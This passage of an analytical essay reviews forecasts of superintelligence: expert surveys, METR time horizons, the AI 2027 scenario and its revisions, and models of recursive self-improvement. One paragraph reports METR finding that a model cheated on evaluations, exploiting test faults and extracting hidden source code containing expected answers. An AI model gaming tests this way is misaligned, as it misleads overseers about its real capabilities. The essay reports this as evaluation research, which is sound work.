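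Smith's point about power matters more than the label. He bets that present AI could defeat humanity if it also had lasting autonomy and memory, capable robots and full control of its own supply chain, though he admits he may be wrong. Robots and factories aren't forms of intelligence, so even on his account a high test score would not be enough. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a species can dominate the planet without dominating its rivals in the technical sense. But it can't show which abilities would be enough against people, because humans gained control of the planet largely through cooperation and inherited knowledge, and an AI system would face people who already have both.

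This reply also avoids the dispute about definitions. A government worried about attacks on its power grid can ask how well a system breaks into computers without deciding how much musical judgement should count towards intelligence. According to Reeves, Easwaran notes that Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, two prominent writers on the risks of AI, avoid the term AGI and prefer to name the particular abilities that concern them.

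### No single threshold and no human-like stage

If intelligence has many dimensions, AI does not become as smart as people at a single moment. Suppose a person scores 50 on each of three abilities, and a machine starts at 40, 20 and 0 and gains ten points a year on each. The machine matches the person on the first ability after one year, the second after three and the third after five.

| Year | First ability | Second ability | Third ability |
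|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 90 | 70 | 50 |

With equal weights, the machine's average reaches the human level in year 3. It reaches that level after about 1.6 years if the first ability counts for 80 per cent and the others for 10 per cent each, and after about 4.4 years if the third counts for 80 per cent. None of these dates is the correct one, so the date of "human-level AI" is indefinite. But by year 5 the machine equals the person on the third ability and is well ahead on the others, so it leads under any weights that count all three. Measuring intelligence on many dimensions therefore doesn't rule out a machine that overtakes the person on all of them.

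The machine in the table is never much like a person, either. By the time it reaches the human level on its weakest ability, it is far above that level on its strongest. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is superhuman in some respects and well below people in others. She reserves "strict AGI" for a system that performs like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks, and argues that superintelligence could arrive without it. Present chatbots would have to become worse at some things to qualify as strict AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain. Even if intelligence had a single scale, a climber would have to pass the three-quarter mark but wouldn't have to take the same path as everyone else. They also deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit.

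In the table, all three abilities are assumed to keep improving. If the third stalled at 30, the machine would never dominate the person, however high the other two rose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantage like this for as long as their minds work differently from machines, so they consider a very powerful savant system more likely than a full superintelligence. They may be right, but working differently doesn't guarantee people a lasting advantage. Computers play chess very differently from people and have no remaining weakness there that a person can reliably exploit. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is also a reason not to assume that any particular human advantage will last.

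A commenter on Reeves's essay, apparently Easwaran, takes a middle position, arguing that however capable AI systems become, they will still do some things that look incredibly dumb and harm their own aims. They may learn to avoid situations that expose these weaknesses, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system attempting something very ambitious is likely to run into a few of them. The commenter accepts that such a system could still threaten humanity, though in stranger ways than most stories suggest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly warn against treating one absurd mistake as proof that a system isn't intelligent, since people fall for optical illusions and are still considered intelligent. Schneider cautions that people might be caught off guard if they expect the warning sign to be a machine that behaves just like a person.

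## How are dates for superintelligence produced, and how far can they be trusted?

If machines overtake people on different abilities in different years, a forecaster has to choose which milestone to date. Many of the best-known forecasts are for something short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, such as a system that can do every job, so using them to date superintelligence requires a further guess. Forecasters produce their dates by asking experts, extending a trend or modelling how AI development might unfold.

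### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers much the same questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 answers from 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast reached 50% in 2116.

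Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests two explanations for the gap. Respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines could do everything better, or they may not have thought carefully. The first explanation is doubtful, because AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what society would adopt. The review also points out that publishing AI research takes different skills from forecasting the whole field. It concludes only that many researchers in 2023 thought something like AGI was a realistic near-term possibility, and the answers can't support much more than that.

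The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Researchers asked for the year when an event would reach a given probability tended to give earlier dates than those asked for its probability by a given year. The answers also changed substantially between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with the date for all tasks moving from 2060 to 2047 and the date for all occupations from 2164 to 2116.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, defines its milestones in more detail. Its main question about general AI requires one system to pass a long adversarial Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was 2031. A system could do all office work and still fail to build the car, so this date depends partly on progress in robotics.

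Samotsvety (2023), a group of experienced forecasters, adapted the Metaculus question by keeping only the Turing test and making it harder. The machine has to compete with a person from the top 5 per cent who can consult experts, and the judges have to seriously try to expose it. GPT-4.5 passed for human in five-minute chats with undergraduates, which is a much lower standard.

### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

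The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

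The year 2050 applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. Experts put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 per cent. For an overall chance of 50 per cent, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5 per cent. The experts gave 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so a straight line between the two points reaches 62.5 per cent in about 2057. This is only approximate, because it combines medians from different questions, but dropping the condition delays the date by roughly seven years.

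A footnote to the same post describes AGI differently, as a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, and the footnote doesn't mention cost. Anyone who answered using the footnote's definition was probably predicting a later event.

Asking panellists to predict the panel's future opinion settles who decides whether AGI has arrived, but the answers are easy to misread. An expert who is certain that 30 per cent of the panel will eventually say progress has been rapid will answer 30 per cent, but that isn't a 30 per cent chance of rapid progress. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics, including the blogger titotal, found an error of this kind. The 2026 question about AGI avoids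 this error by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

A median also doesn't show how much the experts differ. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies imply when they warn of imminent superintelligence. The company heads know more about unreleased models but also have products to sell.

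### How METR fits a time horizon

Extending a trend seems more objective than asking for opinions, and the trend people most often extend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

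METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs half an hour and another two hours, the task counts as one hour. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

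chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Then β is about 0.585, and the curve gives these chances:

| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
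| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |
| 167 hours | 12% |

The last two rows lie outside the range that METR trusts. In May 2026, on the day it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Results on such short tasks can't establish how the curve behaves at 167 hours. A month before the warning, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) had suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete.

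Even within the reliable range, a horizon is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged the task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

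Some recent models have made the measurement harder by cheating. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test or broke the rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

METR published new measurements in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful,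 and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks address the 16-hour ceiling, but the results on judgement raise a separate doubt about whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to the rest of research.

### Four dates from one trend

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. To estimate when AI will complete month-long tasks, divide 167 by the present horizon and count the doublings. From 16 hours, that is

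log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

This takes about 14 months at one doubling every four months, and about 24 months at one every seven. The calculation could also start from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Starting horizon | Doublings | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 3.1 hours, 80% success | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |

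Counting from May 2026 gives dates from July 2027 to September 2029. At 89 days per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach a working month even sooner, after about 10 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* finds a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, but says the choice of tasks might explain the speed. It also plots a scenario in which growth slows back to one doubling every seven months by the end of 2026.

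None of these dates is for superintelligence, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains of interest. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An AI system with a month-long horizon in programming could therefore have a horizon of an hour, or a year, in another field.

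A month on METR's scale is also less than a month in an ordinary job. The tasks are self-contained, a computer can check the results, and the people whose times set the scale know little about the project beforehand. METR compares these people to new employees or freelance contractors. Somebody who has worked on a system for years may finish the same task much faster, and most jobs also involve working with colleagues and pursuing goals that no program can score. People can do month-long tasks, so a machine that succeeds at half of them is useful in the way a contractor is, but far from greatly exceeding people.

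In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the starting point is wrong for real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about how their own staff use AI. He estimates that AI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google, with 80 per cent success. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Starting from 16 minutes, reaching a 167-hour horizon would take 9.3 doublings, or 37 months at the faster rate and 65 at the slower one.

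Part of this gap arises because METR times contractors, and an expert who knows the project might take a tenth as long, as Naam acknowledges. That would leave a factor of only three or four. Under exponential growth, even a 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, or 20 months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continued, the dates would keep moving later. But four months of adjusted data from one company can't establish a long-term rate. His figures are better evidence that benchmark horizons overstate present usefulness.

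### AI 2027 and a curve that reaches infinity

Scenario models include causes that a straight extrapolation omits, such as AI systems that speed up their own development. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company month by month. The company's AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

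*AI 2027* does not simply describe what its writers considered most likely. Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but that median had moved to 2028 by publication. He adds that detail makes a story more useful to think with but less likely to come true. For example, if ten independent events each have an 80 per cent chance, all ten happen only about 11 per cent of the time.

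One of the forecasts behind the scenario started from METR's time horizon and estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman programmer. In some versions, every doubling took the same time. In others, each took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings then take

10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months, which can never exceed 10T. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table shows how much the choice matters when the starting horizon is 16 hours.

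| Target | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 12 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 41 months | 26 months |
| Infinite horizon | Never | 40 months |

In June 2025, titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the accelerating curve had little support in theory or data and largely determined the result. In the last row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at one minute or at 16 hours, so the starting horizon, which METR had carefully measured, hardly affects the result.

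Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended the general shape of the curve and thought a rough model was still better than unaided intuition. He argued that if AI eventually does tasks of every length better than people, its horizon becomes infinite at some date, which can't happen if every doubling takes the same time. This shows that the curve must bend upwards at some point if AI surpasses people in this way, but not whether it has started to bend or by how much, and titotal was right that the dates depend on both.

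Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have since accepted much of the difficulty. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite horizon does, and disagreement over the curve's shape can lead to vastly different dates.

### What the authors changed in 2026

In that August update, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They forecast the date of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers. Their simple version assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The time needed is

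5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. But the present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, and people may overrate a tool they build. The next table changes only this estimate.

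| Uplift in August 2026 | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 |

For their overall forecasts, the three authors combined uplift, time horizons and company revenue, and assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible. They used the same model but weighted the evidence differently.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
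|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median had moved quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought it forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The August update also graded *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. When the scenario appeared, it predicted a superhuman programmer in 23 months, in March 2027. At the slower pace, that would take 26 to 33 months, putting the programmer's arrival between June 2027 and January 2028. The authors deserve credit for grading themselves and for publishing revisions in both directions. But so far they have been able to grade only the early part of the scenario, in which AI improves much as it had before,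 and not the most disputed part, the jump from excellent programmer to superintelligence.

The forecasts changed again three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly an AI that makes a company's human researchers unnecessary, a higher bar than an automated coder. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they inferred that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. That would put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although events were behind the scenario on other measures in the August grading.

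The new evidence fit their model poorly. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. The model had just failed, and nobody has reason to trust it most in the futures it had rated unlikely. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made mistakes, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

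Outsiders can't fully check the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also complained that people were talking about different milestones. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the field who fear extreme risks still expected them in a few years, not within months.

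Agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) shows that their dates tended to get earlier during 2023 and 2024, later during 2025, and earlier again during 2026. They read the same reports and one another's posts, so ten of them may revise their forecasts because of the same new piece of information.

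### Too early, then too late

Some of the first forecasts in AI were much too optimistic. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997, about thirty years longer than they predicted. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More than sixty years later, they still can't. Everybody could recognise a win at chess, but the broader forecast also depended on physical skills and common sense, which Simon had less basis for judging.

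In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts showed much the same pattern. If people had been closing in on a fixed date, later forecasters should have expected a shorter wait. The collection isn't a random sample, because people are more likely to record a bold prediction than to record that they don't know, but it gives little reason to trust a date just because an expert offers it.

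Forecasts of recent test results have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025. In spring 2026, the institute's experts predicted that the longest 80% horizon on METR's tasks would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that January predictions about software looked "much too conservative" a month later.

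These misses are a good reason to expect faster gains on tests than the typical expert does. The same experts predict an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, but that is 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, so even one doubling every seven months would reach it in about ten months. The misses are weaker evidence about AGI. A forecaster can underestimate the olympiad score and still be right that the remaining abilities will take decades, because developers improve fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Simon saw real progress on well-defined problems and wrongly assumed that the rest of human work would follow soon.

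Nobody can yet score a forecast of superintelligence, but the forecasts for 2027 can soon be checked. A superhuman AI researcher should be recognisable, at least inside the company that has one, by what happens to the human research staff. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they will remain untested if companies or governments slow it substantially and no such system appears.

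## Would progress pass through a tipping point?

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 matter mainly because progress could then reach a tipping point, a level of capability past which change becomes abrupt and hard to reverse. This could happen if each AI system helps people build a better successor sooner. Whether it does happen depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how much harder the next one is to make.

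### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him sometimes leave out that condition, but Marcus includes it in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*.

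The weak step in Good's argument is from "better" to "explosion". Suppose a machine with a capability of 100 designs one with 150, which designs one with 175, and each gain is half the last. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 200. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same reply to Good. Even a machine that does all the research may not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if something other than ideas limits the research.

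### A model with one exponent

A simple equation separates the possibilities:

dA/dt = Aᵖ

Here A is capability, t is time in years, and p is the strength of the feedback. If p is 0, capability has no effect on the speed of progress, and if p is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed. The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(p − 1), so it falls over time if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1 and rises if p is above 1. The table shows A for three values of p, starting from 1.

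| p | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | Infinite |

When p is above 1, capability becomes infinite after 1/(p − 1) years. That is two years if p is 1.5, ten years if p is 1.1 and a hundred years if p is 1.01, so a small error in p can move the date by decades. Zvi similarly says of forecasts that small changes in the rate of acceleration can make dramatic differences in timing. Real capability can't become infinite, so the equation must fail at some point, perhaps because chips or electricity run short, but it could still hold for long enough to matter.

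Even the explosive curve has no tipping point. With p at 1.5, the curve reaches infinity in two years from A = 1, one year from A = 4 and six months from A = 16. Quadrupling A always halves the remaining time, so no level of A is special. A tipping point would require p to rise from below 1 to above 1 at some level of A, for instance when AI no longer has to wait for people to choose the experiments.

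*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) studies such a change in a related model that accounts for research getting harder. It finds that the change need not happen at any particular level of capability. Feedback can become self-amplifying before anybody sees progress accelerate, and it can stop amplifying itself when research gets harder. If that is right, nobody could recognise the tipping point from a benchmark score.

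Progress could still be dramatic without an explosion. If p is 1, A reaches about 22,000 after ten years. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* on his blog in September 2026, is agnostic about an explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

### The shape of the curve depends on the scale

The model treats A as if everyone agreed on how to measure it. Suppose that capability follows the first row of the table, with p at 0.5. Another researcher scores the same systems as e^(2(√A − 1)), and a third scores them as 1/(2 − √A)². All three scales rank every system in the same order.

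| Scale | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Third | 1 | 4 | Infinite |

These are the slowing, exponential and explosive curves from the previous table, now describing the same history. If an AI system first designs a working computer chip without human help when it scores 2.25 on the first scale, it does so after one year whichever scale is used. The choice of units affects the shape of the curve but not the date on which a machine first does a named task.

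If Lifland is right, the time horizon would, like the third scale, reach infinity one day even though AI's ability would not, so the third scale may be less contrived than it looks.

A claim about an intelligence explosion needs a unit that is meaningful in itself. The philosopher David Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. "Orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no meaning on an IQ scale, because the scale has no true zero.

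Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid the problem by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power developers need to train a model to a fixed level. The computing power needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Computing power has a true zero, so "twice as efficient" has a clear meaning. But measuring how efficiently developers can reach an old level doesn't show how much a new level is worth.

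### Why the sceptics expect no explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis rests on unsupported assumptions about growth. In *Summary*, an account of the paper, Harris describes the process that defenders of the hypothesis have in mind, in which one round of self-improvement leaves a system better equipped for the next. This is plausible, but the next round is also a harder problem. Whether it takes more or less time depends on whether the system's ability or the problem's difficulty has grown more, and only evidence about research can settle that.

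Evidence from other fields favours Thorstad. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which a 1 per cent increase in existing knowledge raised the output of new ideas by much less than 1 per cent. Steady progress in those industries required ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI show the same pattern if people do all the research. They don't establish what happens when better AI also provides more and better researchers, which is the new element in Good's argument.

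Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself but thinks this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Further acceleration would also need exponentially more computing power and money, and Naam saw no sign that progress had sped up. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

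Unlike Naam, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, find that AI progress has accelerated. But they also find that each further unit of progress has cost more in research spending. If they are right, larger company budgets may have produced the acceleration, in which case it would end when those budgets stopped growing.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own speed, and they expect adoption to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. In their view, even an abrupt advance in a laboratory would not change society equally abruptly. The argument is strong for offices and hospitals but weaker for AI research,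 where a company can start using a new model the day its training ends.

### What AI companies report

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and 18 others published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper that takes the possibility seriously. It cites Anthropic's report that in August its AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

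Anthropic produced the 26 per cent figure itself and used its own models to rate the work. A model might rate another model's work too generously, and outsiders can't check how the company distinguished leading a task from helping with it. Generous grading alone probably doesn't explain a rise from 1 to 26 per cent, but the exact number deserves little weight.

The share of work that AI does also differs from the speed of progress. Suppose AI finishes its share instantly and people do the rest at their old pace.

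| Share of work done by AI | Overall speed |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

On these assumptions, automating the last tenth of the work speeds up research far more than automating the first quarter, which makes little difference. This is perhaps the best reason to expect something like a tipping point, because a company could automate most of its research without much visible effect and then speed up sharply. There is also reason to doubt it, because the last tenth may contain the tasks that are hardest to automate, such as deciding which results are worth pursuing.

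People therefore disagree about what the same figures mean. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. It reports that some observers see AI's role in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argues for the first view from the combined trend of many benchmarks, though he concedes that each has flaws. Most of these benchmarks reward work that a computer can check, and combining them doesn't remove that bias.

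METR's later assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research. According to Noahpinion, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up of late 2025. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. METR measured capability on an index that Anthropic built for internal use.

In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. He thinks this would largely meet Anthropic's own definition of recursive self-improvement. The two statements are compatible, because the pace may not have doubled, or the doubling may not last.

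Even a confirmed doubling would not show that p is above 1. If better tools double the speed of research at every level of capability, the simple model becomes dA/dt = 2Aᵖ. With p at 0.5, A reaches 9 instead of 4 after two years, but the percentage growth rate still falls. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also concludes that higher research productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Evidence of an explosion would have to show the pace continuing to rise without any growth in staff or computing power.

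### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

r × u × k > 1

- r is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1 per cent increase in research effort.
- u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
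- k is the number of index points that developers gain when efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

They set r at 1, because both efficiency and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year. In Epoch AI's data, k is about 6.5, so the condition is met if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this measure Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

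Claude Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. If that agent gave no benefit at first and Anthropic's staff were right that AI later made them four times as productive, the gain per point was

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.09

or 9 per cent, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers produced self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table applies their formula to all three figures.

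| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times |

The lowest figure gives a shortfall within Naam's estimated range of 5 to 10. The highest does too, once the calculation includes what research requires besides people's work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain for staff multiplies total effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The gain per point is then about 3 per cent, and the loop would have to be 5 times stronger.

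But other plausible inputs push the result towards an explosion. The return per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing.

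The value of r is also uncertain. According to 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese press account of the joint paper, studies of three areas of AI research give central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9. At 1.9, the threshold falls from 15 to about 8 per cent, so the 9 per cent figure would just exceed it.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining, but that it could be in the near future. The first claim is more likely right than wrong, because the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated and counts only staff. It could still be wrong, because the uncertainty in the inputs is larger than the estimated distance to the threshold. Outsiders have almost no data on what companies spend on running AI systems for research, one of the figures the calculation most needs.

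### A year of progress in five weeks

The joint paper considers what would happen after full automation. A company could copy AI researchers, unlike human ones. By one estimate, a leading company's present computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the few thousand people who now do such work at one company. If r stays between 1.2 and 1.9, AI progress could become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

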